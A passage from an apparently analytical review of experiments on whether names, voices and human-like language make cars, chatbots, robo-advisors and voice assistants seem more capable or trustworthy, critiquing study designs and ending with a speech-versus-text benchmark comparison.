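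The questionnaire had eight items on trust, such as how safe people would feel if they owned the car and how willing they were to give up control to it. The researchers also took staying calm during the crash as a sign of trust. They compared each driver's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the collision with an earlier baseline, and 42 students watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled they looked. After the crash, participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and its maker were for it, and how severely each should be punished if the same thing happened in real life.

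The last column of the table compares the two autonomous cars using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The trust, liking and blame scores are standardised, so 0 is roughly the average for all participants.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Autonomous car | Iris | Iris compared with autonomous car |
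|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anthropomorphism" (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | higher, *d* = 0.65 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | higher, *d* = 0.48 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | not significant (*p* = .14) |
| Calmness (heart rate and startle) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | higher, *d* = 0.68 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | not significant (*p* = .55) |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | lower, *d* = 0.44 |
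| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% | not significant |

### An "anthropomorphism" score that measures ability

The anthropomorphism score averages people's ratings of how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route. Waytz and colleagues meant these four ratings to measure how far people saw the car as having a human-like mind that thinks and feels. But a self-driving car has to sense traffic, predict it and plan a route, so someone could rate the car highly on all four without thinking it had a mind. In Slate (2014), Waytz described the finding in terms of ability, writing that people readily grant such cars "humanlike intelligence".

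The score is therefore better read as perceived capability, and Iris scored clearly higher than the other autonomous car. If the scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 would put about 74% of the Iris group above the other car's average. Unlike the Godspeed questionnaire, this one has no separate scale for human-likeness, so we can't tell whether Iris also seemed more human as well as more capable.

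Nor can we tell whether people overestimated Iris, because the researchers did not measure how well the simulated car could anticipate or plan.

The higher score may also have been a reasonable inference. Both groups heard what was about to happen, but the warning seemed to come from the car in the Iris group and from the experimenter in the other. When drivers in the Iris group were asked how well the car could anticipate events, they had just heard it appear to do so. The driving was identical, but only Iris appeared able to give warnings, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of human-like cues.

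### Calmer drivers and less blame

People trusted Iris more overall (*p* = .02). Overall trust is an average of ten measures: the eight questionnaire answers, heart rate and startle. On the questionnaire alone, the difference between the two autonomous cars was in the predicted direction (*d* of about 0.3) but not significant. A study with roughly 33 people per group would usually miss an effect of that size. Judging by the group averages, heart rate and startle account for nearly half of the overall difference, though they are only two of the ten measures.

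The result depends a lot on whether calmness in a crash is a sign of trust. Drivers of the unnamed autonomous car were no calmer than drivers of the ordinary car, even though they reported far more trust in their car. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated (0.28). A familiar recorded voice might soothe people, or a live experimenter might make them tense, and either would produce the same pattern even if people thought no differently of the car's driving.

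Inattention is a less likely explanation for the Iris group's calm, since drivers in both autonomous groups looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time. Time spent looking away is also the closest the experiment comes to measuring reliance, and it shows no difference between the groups. The crash couldn't reveal over-reliance, because even a driver who distrusted the car and watched the road closely could not have avoided it.

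The blame result fits the idea that Iris seemed more competent. Waytz and colleagues argue that when two parties might be responsible for an accident, people tend to blame the one they consider less able. By the same reasoning, they expected that Iris would have received more credit if it had avoided the crash. The other driver was at fault here, so people who blamed Iris less were arguably judging the crash more accurately. The experiment didn't test whether they would also have excused Iris for a mistake of its own.

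### Did a mind make the difference?

Waytz and colleagues concluded that people trusted Iris more because it seemed to have a mind. They supported this with a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether differences in one measure could account for a treatment's effect on another. They coded the ordinary car as 0, the autonomous car as 1 and Iris as 2, and found that the anthropomorphism score statistically accounted for a link between the type of car and overall trust.

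The analysis included the ordinary car, which cannot steer itself and so would get low marks both for planning a route and for being trusted to drive. The ordinary and autonomous cars' anthropomorphism scores differed by 3.2 points, more than twice the 1.4-point gap between the autonomous car and Iris. The larger gap could have produced much of the statistical link between anthropomorphism and trust, whatever effect the name and voice had. And since the "anthropomorphism" questions were about ability, the link may mean only that people trust a car more when they think it drives well.

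*Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025), a later experiment with 84 people, found that combining human-like cues can reduce trust in a car even as it makes the car seem to have more of a mind. The car's agent addressed some drivers by name, expressed emotions to others, and did both or neither for the rest. Drivers who got both were more likely to see the car as having a mind capable of experience than those who got only one. But they behaved less trustingly than drivers who got emotion alone, and they found the car less useful than drivers who got either feature alone. The experiment tested the use of the driver's name, not a name for the car, so it isn't a retest of Iris.

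### A name, a gender and a voice at once

Iris differed from the other autonomous car in its name, its female identity and its voice, and any of these could have caused the effects. Popular accounts of the study have not always made this clear. For example, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* credits qualities as simple as "a name and a gender" in a sentence that doesn't mention the voice.

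To separate the effect of the name from that of the voice, the researchers would have needed at least two more cars, one with a name but no voice and one with a voice but no name. The first is easier to test with a text chatbot. Even with those extra cars, the comparison with the experimenter would remain a problem. Both groups heard someone talk them through the drive, so the experiment compared the car's recorded voice with a live experimenter's, rather than speech with silence. This was a sensible way to give both groups similar information, but the experimenter's presence also differed between the groups.

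The experiment is still a reasonable way for a manufacturer to test whether the whole package affects drivers, and General Motors partly funded it. But it is a poor basis for saying that a name or a voice by itself makes a car seem more capable.

### Changing one cue at a time

*How Does Talking with a Human-like Machine in a Self-Driving Car Affect...* (Kim, Kwon and Park, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the voice. Thirty students in South Korea each took three simulated two-minute drives through a city. One agent had a machine voice, another had a human-sounding voice, and a third combined the human-sounding voice with conversational habits such as showing empathy and asking questions. Kim, Kwon and Park call the second and third voices human, but their description of the method indicates that both came from text-to-speech software.

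Ratings of human-likeness rose from 2.77 for the machine voice to 5.01 for the third agent on a seven-point scale, and changing the voice alone raised them significantly. Trust and perceived safety did not differ significantly between the three agents. The students were less willing to use the agent with the human-sounding voice and no conversational habits (3.88) than the one with the machine voice (4.56). In interviews, some said the machine voice seemed more reliable because it only gave information. The drives contained no hazards, so the students had little reason to worry about safety with any of the agents. The sample of 30 people was also too small to rule out a small effect.

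The gender of the voice may matter too. In *Female Voice Agents in Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, 20 people in a driving simulator tried male and female agents, each with and without a robot body. They rated the female voice without a body as the most competent. University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) reports a study in which drivers trusted an automated car more when its voice matched their own gender. If that holds generally, the effect of a female voice like Iris's would depend partly on the driver's gender. In the 2014 experiment, 52 of the 100 people were women.

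The largest of these tests kept the voice constant and changed its wording. *"Warning!" Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments in which participants watched a video from the driver's seat of a self-driving car. The car overtook a stopped bus and hit a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it. In some versions the assistant spoke in the first person, with lines such as "I am looking for opportunities to overtake". In others it gave the same information about "the vehicle", and in a third set it was silent. Half of the videos also showed a small humanoid robot on the dashboard.

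Early results from this work, reported by Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues in *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, had seemed to favour first-person speech. Among 147 people, the combined competence score was 268 out of a possible 600 with first-person speech and 207 with third-person speech, though the overall effect of speech style just missed significance (*p* = .057). Both scripts introduced the assistant as "Avia", so the name could not explain the difference.

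The full experiments, with 296, 199 and 192 people, gave little support to either cue:

| Experiment | What changed | Trust after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| First | The assistant kept looking for a chance to overtake | Speech style affected one of three measures, but first-person speech did not beat third-person speech; the robot had no effect |
| Second | The assistant sounded more cautious | The robot raised trust on one of three measures |
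| Third | The car handled four stopped buses safely before the crash | Neither speech style nor the robot had a significant effect on any of three measures |

In the third experiment, people also rated competence after each encounter with a bus. Their ratings rose over the four safe encounters and dropped steeply after the crash. These changes were far larger than any difference between the versions of the assistant. Wallbridge and colleagues point out that earlier simulator studies, in which a robot raised ratings of competence or trust, involved only cars that drove without incident. A human-like assistant might therefore raise a car's ratings only while nothing goes wrong.

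These studies don't refute the 2014 result. None of them repeated it with the same combination of cues, and Wallbridge and colleagues' participants watched a video instead of sitting in a simulator. The Kim and Wallbridge teams measured trust with questionnaires, and Waytz and colleagues had found no significant difference on questionnaires either, so on that measure the studies more or less agree. Neither team measured heart rate or startle, so their results don't show whether a car like Iris keeps people calmer in a crash.

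Derakhshan, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues (2022), in *Talking Cars, Doubtful Users*, analysed questionnaires from 7,850 people who had taken a virtual-reality ride. People trusted the car more and found it more useful when it explained its decisions aloud, but they were less inclined to use it. The explanations gave passengers information, so this was not a test of voice alone. The result is still a reason to be careful about using reported trust to predict what people will do.

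### The assistant may not be the driver

In the Iris experiment the voice represented the car, but in real cars the talking assistant and the driving software are usually separate systems. Hardin (2026) notes in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that the characters in NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI cars mostly handle functions such as entertainment and information. Researchers have also built assistants that answer questions about the driving. If a passenger asks one of these why the car braked, it may have to guess from the car's behaviour, as another passenger would, while its answer appears to come from the driving software.

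A passenger who has a long and sensible conversation with the assistant might conclude that the car is clever. That may be a fair judgement of the assistant, but it isn't evidence of how the car will handle a cyclist in the rain. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), people rated an in-car agent based on ChatGPT as more competent than one with scripted lines (5.03 against 4.29). The ChatGPT agent could respond to what people said, so it may well have deserved the higher rating for conversation. The rating would be an overestimate only if people extended it to the driving.

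Whether they do is mostly unknown. Hardin offers an argument and a research plan, not an experiment, and says that nobody has studied how passengers react on learning that the driving system and the entertainment system are separate. Hardin cites a study in which a seemingly obvious remedy, giving the two systems different voices, made no significant difference to trust. Hardin also cites Ban and Jeon's review, *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025), as evidence that human-like agents make drivers over-rely on driving features. But Ban and Jeon warn that studies differ in how they define, build and measure human-likeness, which makes it hard to attribute such an effect to any particular cue.

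It would help to ask about each of the car's functions separately. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that a general trust rating can hide the difference between trusting a car's navigation advice, its explanations of hazards and its control of the vehicle. Waytz and colleagues asked about trust in the car's driving, but their question about how "smart" the car was could have covered any of these. A driver could sensibly have rated Iris highly for keeping people informed and lower for steering.

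## Human and machine names for chatbots

A text chatbot has no voice, so researchers can use one to test the effect of a name alone, which the experiment with the car called Iris could not do. There is some reason to expect an effect. *Can you tell me about yourself?* (Liu, Xu and Yao, 2023) cites psychological research in which people's names significantly affected how intelligent and competent others thought they were. But that research is about differences between human names, so it doesn't show that a chatbot called Sam will seem cleverer than one called Chatbot.

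### Emma and ChatBotX

For *Living up to the chatbot hype*, Araujo (2018) built two working chatbots for an imaginary online flower shop. One was named Emma and wrote informally, and people opened and closed the chat with words like "hello" and "goodbye". The other was named ChatBotX and wrote in formal, computer-like language, and people typed commands such as "start" and "quit". Neither had a picture. People had up to three minutes to get the chatbot to change the address on an order of flowers.

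Araujo also varied the instructions. Some people read that they would be using "a virtual agent powered by artificial intelligence (AI)" that used machine learning to hold conversations, while others read only that it was a "virtual agent". Most of the 207 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and the rest were students or people who saw the study on Facebook. The analysis covered 175 of the 207.

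People rated Emma as more human than ChatBotX, by 1.17 points on seven-point scales such as "machine-like" to "human-like". Emma also scored 1.39 points higher on ten-point ratings of how likeable, sociable, friendly and personal the chatbot was. Social presence, the feeling of being with another being that reacts to you, did not differ significantly between the two (*p* = .31).

Mentioning AI made no overall difference to any of these ratings, but people who had read about AI rated ChatBotX 1.29 points lower for friendliness and the related traits, and 0.95 points lower for social presence, than people who had not. Emma's ratings did not change significantly. Araujo suggests that the description reminded people that ChatBotX was a machine, while Emma's human-like cues mattered more to them than the description. This was in 2018, and the word "AI" may well create different expectations now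 that so many people have used language models.

Araujo did not ask how competent the chatbots seemed. One of the seven questions about social presence was about how far people felt they were dealing with "an intelligent being", but the paper gives only the combined score. According to the conversation logs, the chatbots changed the address for 91% of people, so asking people how often they expected the chatbot to succeed would have shown whether they overestimated it. The closest measure to a performance rating is satisfaction with how the company handled the request, which was not significantly higher with Emma.

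Araujo concludes that human-like "language or name" was enough to make a chatbot seem more human. But the name, the writing style and the greetings all changed together, so the experiment can't show whether the name alone would have been enough.

### Changing only the name

Liu and colleagues did change the name separately. They told people they were developing a chatbot and showed them a screenshot of a short conversation with it. The chatbot's name was "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot", and the rest of the conversation stayed the same. The researchers introduced it either as a source of professional health advice or as a companion, which made six versions (a 3 × 2 design). People then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to tell the chatbot 20 kinds of personal information, such as their age, address and mental state.

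The name made no detectable difference to how willing people were to share information (*p* = .93). The chatbot's purpose made a small difference, with people more willing to share information with the health adviser (6.49) than with the companion (5.91). The name also had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. This suggests that Emma seemed more human mainly because of how it wrote, though Araujo's participants chatted with Emma, while Liu and colleagues' participants only read someone else's conversation with Sam.

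Liu and colleagues think their change of name may have been too weak, because many people failed a question that asked them to pick out the chatbot's name afterwards. But they excluded the 82 of 381 recruits who failed, so the 299 people they analysed had all picked the right name, though a few may have guessed. Forgetfulness is therefore not a good explanation for why "Sam" made no difference. A name may still affect someone who says "Alexa" aloud several times a day differently from someone who reads one screenshot.

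This experiment also didn't measure how competent the chatbot seemed. Willingness to share personal information depends on trust and privacy, and someone might tell a chatbot their age even if they thought it was useless.

### When the name comes with a face

Companies often give a named chatbot a picture as well. *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* (Tsai and Chuan, 2024, *International Journal of Communication*) tested names and pictures together in an experiment in Taiwan, using chatbots that showed people short Red Bull videos. One chatbot introduced itself as Xiao-Luo and had a picture of a human face. The other introduced itself as Red Bull's chatbot and had a picture of a product. Each had a chatty version, which asked people how their day had been, used emojis and called them by name, and a plainer version. Each of the 168 participants talked to one of the four versions for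 at least three minutes.

Tsai and Chuan expected the human name and face to make the chatbot seem warmer and more fun, but the opposite happened. On seven-point scales, Xiao-Luo scored 3.83 for warmth and 3.00 for entertainment value, against 5.33 and 5.53 for the chatbot without a human name or face. The name and face did make the chatbot seem more human-like. In a check with 103 other people, Xiao-Luo had scored 3.94 for human-likeness, against 2.06 for the other chatbot.

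Tsai and Chuan suggest that people were amused by the contrast between an obvious machine and its sociable messages. This could explain why the chatty Red Bull bot did well, but not why people also preferred the bot without a human identity when it wrote plainly. Alternatively, a human name and face may have led people to expect human conversation, which the plain messages did not provide. This fits the finding that the chatty style raised Xiao-Luo's warmth from 3.09 to 4.46 but made no significant difference to the other bot's. People may also have liked the product picture itself.

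Tsai and Chuan measured warmth instead of competence because warmth matters more for people's emotional reactions. They cite an earlier experiment in which human-like appearance or behaviour made consumer robots seem warmer but not more competent. So even if Xiao-Luo had seemed warmer, this would not have been evidence that it seemed more competent.

*Blame the Bot*, by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, offers more direct evidence about expectations. It draws on data from a telecommunications company and four experiments on customer-service chatbots with human-like features such as names and avatars. When the chatbot was more human-like, customers who were angry before the chat began were less satisfied, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Other customers did not react this way. The researchers attribute the effect to inflated expectations, formed before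 the chat, of what the chatbot could do.

That is close to what Becker and colleagues claim about names, and it is the best support for their view among the chatbot studies. But a customer who sees both a name and a face might be responding to either. The experiments also weaken the argument that human-like features simply impress people, since the main practical result was that some customers were more disappointed.

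### Jessie and "Jessie (bot)"

One large experiment did measure perceived competence. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot try to persuade 790 people to donate some or all of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Some people saw the name "Jessie" next to every message the chatbot sent, and others saw "Jessie (bot)". Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on five-point scales, including one from "incompetent" to "competent".

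The label had no significant effect on how competent, confident, warm or sincere the chatbot seemed. Its only significant effect was that people found the conversation more natural when the label included "(bot)", perhaps because they expected less from a bot. The label also didn't change whether people thought they were talking to a machine. About 34% of those who saw "Jessie" believed it was a person, as did about 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)".

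Shi and colleagues then found that people who thought Jessie was a person rated it as more competent than those who thought it was a bot. When they repeated their analysis with only the people whose belief matched the label, "Jessie (bot)" now scored lower on every impression, including competence.

This second result is not good evidence that the label affected how competent the chatbot seemed. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but people formed their own beliefs about whether they were talking to a human, and a chatbot that happened to give someone sensible replies would probably seem both more competent and more human. Shi and colleagues found that people who thought the chatbot competent were more likely to take it for a person. Dropping everyone who doubted the label doesn't solve this problem, because it still compares people who thought they were talking to a human with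 people who thought they were talking to a bot.

Later researchers seem to have overlooked this distinction. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) cites a study in which a chatbot "with a human name" came across as more competent, confident, sincere and warm, and received more donations. The four traits and the donations match Shi and colleagues' experiment, so that is apparently the study cited. But both chatbots in that experiment had the same human name. The difference in competence came from what people believed, not from the label alone.

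Changing more than a name also had no significant effect on perceived intelligence in a voice-interface experiment. *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (2024) compared designs based on human and non-human metaphors for health and finance. The type of metaphor made no significant difference in either area or overall (*p* = .504), and it accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in the overall ratings.

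### Financial advisers called Charles and Alex

Researchers have tested names more carefully on robo-advisors, programs that give investment advice. Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2020), in *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, compared human advisers and robo-advisors with and without a name. A name made people more likely to follow a human adviser's recommendation and less likely to follow a robo-advisor's. According to *Don't name your robo-adviser*, in the newsletter klementoninvesting, the first experiment had 108 students and the named robo-advisor was called Charles.

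In a second experiment, people relied less on a named robo-advisor for a task they thought was relatively complex and more for one they thought was relatively simple, such as deciding whether to rebalance a portfolio. Nobody seems to know why. The newsletter speculates that for difficult tasks people want either a person they know or an impersonal machine, and a named machine is neither.

This research also comes fairly close to measuring perceived capability. An earlier working paper, *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* (2018), reports that differences in the adviser's credibility statistically accounted for the effect on whether people followed its advice. Making the robo-advisor more human apparently made it less believable, the opposite of what Becker and colleagues' claim would predict. Credibility can include honesty as well as skill, so the result doesn't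 show that people thought Charles was worse at investing.

In the working paper, people also learned that the recommended investment had done worse than the alternatives. They then cut their reliance on later advice more if the robo-advisor had fewer human characteristics. People might be more forgiving of a human-like adviser, or they might simply have relied more on the less human one to begin with, and so had more trust to lose.

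A newer experiment had the opposite result. Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky had 298 people in relationships consider hypothetical investment advice from their partner, an unnamed robo-advisor or a robo-advisor called Alex. People trusted Alex more than the unnamed program and were as willing to take its advice as their partner's (described in Dolan, 2026, *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*).

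Hermann and Alberhasky distinguished cognitive trust (belief in an adviser's skill and reliability) from affective trust (the feeling that the adviser cares). The name worked mainly through affective trust, so people may have accepted Alex's advice more readily without thinking much more of its ability. If this also happens with real money, a name could lead people to rely too much on a program even when they don't overestimate its ability. The experiment can't show whether a name causes such overreliance, because the choices were hypothetical and the researchers did not compare how people responded to good and bad advice.

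The two teams used different names, tasks and participants, and any of these could explain why their results differ. Switching from one fund to another might count as a simple task. If it does, Hodge and colleagues' second experiment would also lead us to expect a name to help. Back and Morana describe a similar conflict in the wider research on robo-advisors, where features such as names have made advisers less credible in some studies and more trusted in others.

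The part of Becker and colleagues' claim about names therefore has little evidence behind it. Very few experiments change only a name, and even fewer of those measure how capable people think the system is. Hermann and Alberhasky's experiment comes closest to supporting the claim, because their measure of trust included belief in the adviser's competence. But the effect came mostly from the other part of that measure, and Hodge and colleagues found that a name can also make people less willing to take a machine's advice. None of these experiments compared people's opinion of a named system with its tested ability, so none can show that a name makes people overestimate a system.

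### Describing a product in human terms

Before trying an AI system, users may also see it described in advertisements or news stories as "smart" or as something that "decides". Critics worry that such language makes AI seem more capable than it is. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy research centre at Georgetown Law, announced that she would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", partly for this reason.

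In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in two surveys of 954 people in total. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two legal advisers, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. The human-like descriptions used four kinds of language: words for thinking ("know", "believe"), words for acting independently ("choose", "monitor"), biological terms ("neurons") and words for communicating ("tell", "ask"). For each pair, participants saw a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, and had to choose between the two products.

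For some questions, people chose the product they would trust for their own use. For others, they chose the product they thought would give "better output", meaning more correct or more helpful output, which is close to choosing the more capable product. The table shows how often people chose the product with the human-like description for the second kind of question. If the language made no difference, the figure should be about 50%.

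| Type of product | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 57% | 51% |
| Personal assistants | 53% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 53% | 49% |
| Drones | 48% | 53% |
| Legal advice | 48% | 51% |
| Online health diagnosis | 47% | 53% |
| Tutoring | 48% | 54% |
| Shopping | 54% | 48% |
| All products | 51% | 51% |

Only the 57% for recommender systems differed significantly from an even split. For seven of the eight types, the preference reversed between the surveys. This may be partly because the researchers gave each type of product a different kind of human-like language the second time, but chance would also produce such reversals. With nearly 5,000 choices in all, even a fairly small general preference would have been visible.

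The answers about personal trust were also close to even overall, at 51%, but for personal assistants, people chose the human-like description 56% of the time in both surveys. That preference is small, but personal assistants are the products that companies most often give a human name and voice.

Forced choices don't measure how much people trusted either product. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less harm. Inie and colleagues also kept each product's name the same in both descriptions, so they did not test names. When people had to choose which legal adviser would give better output, they picked "Judy" 313 times and "JurisDecide" 304 times, though the two products did different things.

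### Human-like language about AI in general

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 to read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The researchers edited the excerpts into two versions, one with human-like language and one with plain language. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the plain version stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

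Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The final sample was 815 people, including 97 who read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers added this "Doomsday" group to check that a single reading session could change people's minds at all.

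After reading about catastrophic risks, people took a much less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But it made little difference whether the other articles used human-like language. Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, so they can provide evidence of no effect. Across both technologies, the data favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures.

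The thirteenth measure, a question about whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years, is one of the most relevant here. The result was inconclusive for the two technologies together, but there was weak evidence that the wording mattered for language models alone. On the matching question about doctors, the evidence favoured no effect for the two technologies together but was inconclusive for language models alone. With 13 measures, one weak result could easily be chance. Still, the evidence against an effect is less firm for judgements of ability than the overall result suggests. These questions were also about AI's future ability, not its current ability.

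Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months might have an effect that one session does not. Their readers had also probably formed opinions of language models from using them, and changing a few verbs may not do much to alter those opinions. The researchers cite an experiment by Dorsch and Deroy (2025) that tested whether calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable" changed people's opinion of it and also found no overall effect.

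Descriptions can still change what people think of a system, as the "basic" and "advanced" start-up screens did in Branigan and colleagues' picture-naming game. But those screens made explicit claims about ability. Inie's and Hou's teams tried to change only the wording and keep the claims the same. A company that wants its product to seem more capable would probably do better to say it is more capable than to say it "thinks".

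## Voice assistants in use: what people expect and what the systems can do

In most of the experiments so far, people encountered a voice or a name for a few minutes. Phone assistants let researchers interview people who had used a talking system for months and could compare their expectations with their experience. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Google launched Google Now a year later. Those versions are outdated, and we can learn little from their failures about current systems' abilities. But researchers still cite interviews with their users as evidence that human-like assistants lead people to expect more than the systems can do.

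### From full sentences to keywords

Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people who had regularly used an assistant for at least a month (*Like Having a Really bad PA*, 2016). Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two who used both Siri and Google Now.

People tended to begin by speaking as they would to another person, such as by asking whether to take an umbrella. They then cut the request down to keywords until the assistant gave them what they wanted, and one woman had worked out that the word "weather" was enough. They also slowed down, exaggerated their pronunciation and sometimes changed their accent.

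People usually stopped asking for a task after two to six failed attempts. Sarah, a magazine editor who had tried Siri while driving and while looking after her children, gave it the benefit of the doubt at first, then decided "you're always going to be rubbish". Most people ended up using their assistant for simple tasks like reminders and weather forecasts. Phoning someone was the task they most often refused to give it, because it might ring the wrong person.

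Among the 14 people studied, those who knew less about technology had higher expectations at the start. They were also more likely to call Siri "he" or "she" and to blame themselves when it failed. Those who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less and forgave more. The study was small and included no experiment, so it can't show that thinking of Siri as a person raised people's expectations. A lack of technical knowledge could explain both.

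Luger and Sellen partly blame jokes for users' inflated expectations. All but one of the users had started by playing with the assistant, often looking for its funny replies. These nearly always worked because the designers had written them for particular phrases. Denise, an account manager, found that Siri struggled to understand her but "nailed the jokes". A witty answer to an odd question makes an assistant seem able to understand almost anything, even though it has only matched a phrase on a list.

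The interviews also allow a rough comparison of a more and a less human-like product. Users saw Siri as having a personality and Google Now as a way to search by voice, and nobody called Google Now "he" or "she". Luger and Sellen report that Google Now's users had more accurate expectations. This finding would support the idea that personality misleads people, but it rests on five users, two of whom also used Siri. One of the other three, Emily, said her expectations "were always high" and the product had still not met them.

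Some people may have expected too little. Half of the 14 users said they didn't know what their assistant could do, which left some feeling overwhelmed and led others to assume it could do very little. Someone who has learned to speak in keywords may also never find out that a later version understands full sentences.

### People who had mostly stopped

People who use a voice assistant regularly have found it worth keeping. In *What can I help you with?*, Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) studied mostly former and infrequent users. They cite a survey in which 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri but only 30% used it regularly. Of their own 20 participants, all from a university, 11 no longer used Siri and another five used it less than once a month.

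Each participant did six everyday tasks with Siri, such as sending a text message and finding a recipe, and joined a group discussion the next day. Some were impressed, though tasks often took several attempts. Siri repeatedly misrecognized one person's "meal" as "mail". Participants felt they had to "speak like a telegram", but a few thought Siri replied more naturally when they spoke more naturally.

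Participants generally liked Siri's voice. One heard "a real kind of empathy" in it, and several thought that changing Siri's accent gave it a different personality. But participants also described talking to Siri as giving commands, and pointed out that it couldn't remember what they had told it. One suggested that "maybe we should stop trying to make Siri like a person", since a person's abilities are limited.

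Cowan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness may set unrealistic expectations, and suggest, as Moore has, that a less human voice might help. But most of the reasons people gave for not using Siri would still apply if it had a robotic voice. They felt embarrassed talking to a phone in public, disliked having to touch the screen halfway through a supposedly hands-free task, and worried about what Apple did with their recordings. They also wanted Siri to work with apps that Apple hadn't made.

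### How people describe an assistant's humanness

For a 2019 paper by Doyle and colleagues, 21 people described Siri, Alexa and a human using pairs of opposites. The researchers sorted the 266 pairs into eight themes. The largest theme, with 72 pairs, was about what each of the three knew. Only 17 pairs were about the voice, and these mostly concerned how clear or expressive it was. The descriptions later went into the Partner Modelling Questionnaire.

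People found the assistants' voices easy to understand but cold. They knew that the assistants could answer questions but couldn't really hold a conversation. Attempts to make the assistants seem human sometimes backfired. When Alexa said that it liked the band Queen, one person found this very human-like and another felt "manipulated". A third heard Alexa refer to the television series *The X-Files* and immediately pictured "whatever Silicon Valley guy on his lunch break" had written the line.

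Participants also rated the assistants as faster and more accurate than the human on facts. One reasoned that computers "don't make errors" because they are automated. This is clearly an overestimate, and it comes from thinking of the assistant as a machine. Becker and colleagues worry that a human-like voice leads people to expect human abilities, but a machine-like voice might lead them to expect the reliability of a calculator.

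The method probably made people more likely to notice the assistants' limits, because they had just spoken to a person and had to say how the three partners differed. They also described the assistants after using them, so the study can't show what they expected beforehand.

### What interviews cannot separate

People encountered Siri's voice together with its name, its jokes and Apple's advertising. Cowan and colleagues based their six tasks partly on that advertising. Someone who expected Siri to book cinema tickets might have got the idea from the voice or from an advertisement. Novelty matters too, since few people in 2014 had enough experience of talking to a phone to know what to expect.

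The lack of menus may have mattered even more. A menu shows people what a program can do. Without one, users have to guess, and they will sometimes overestimate what the assistant can do. A text-only assistant without menus would have had the same problem.

People also described their expectations from memory, months or years later and after being disappointed, and disappointment can make earlier hopes seem higher than they were. Neither team asked people to predict how often an assistant would succeed and then counted how often it did. The interviews are good evidence that people were disappointed and changed how they spoke, but they can't show how much people overestimated the assistants or how much of that came from the voice.

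### The same problems in text and in speech

Voice assistants' abilities have changed enormously since 2014. Voice modes now use language models, which can attempt almost any question. Researchers test these systems with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. Some benchmarks present the same problems in writing and aloud.

For *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) took 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks, reworded them to make sense when spoken, and used synthetic speech to ask 12 voice systems the questions. One set had 115 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5, then a leading text model from OpenAI, solved 86 of these problems, while GPT-realtime, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation, solved 7.

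The table adds two other systems that help explain the gap. GPT-4o is an older text model that answers without first working through a problem at length. Lin and colleagues built LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 does the reasoning and a faster model turns it into speech. The averages weight all five sets of questions equally.

| System | Answers in | Average wait before the answer starts | Maths problems solved, out of 115 | Average score |
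|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime | Speech | 2.7 seconds | 7 (6.1%) | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 1.0 seconds | 12 (10.4%) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 (low effort) | Text | 4.5 seconds | 86 (74.8%) | 51.7% |
| LiveAnswer | Speech | 10.5 seconds | 68 (59.1%) | 27.0% |

GPT-5 solved 79 more mathematics problems than GPT-realtime and 74 more than GPT-4o, which answered in text. GPT-4o's five-problem lead over GPT-realtime could easily be chance, so most of the gap in mathematics is between a model that reasons before answering and models that don't. GPT-4o had a wider lead on simple factual questions, getting 37.5% right to GPT-realtime's 27.4%, but it could search the web and GPT-realtime apparently could not.

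Lin and colleagues deliberately used text models built for accuracy as their standard, and they say their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. It therefore doesn't show whether speaking makes a given model less able. But 86 against seven was the right comparison in 2025 for someone deciding whether to type a hard question or ask it aloud.

### Why answering aloud can cost accuracy

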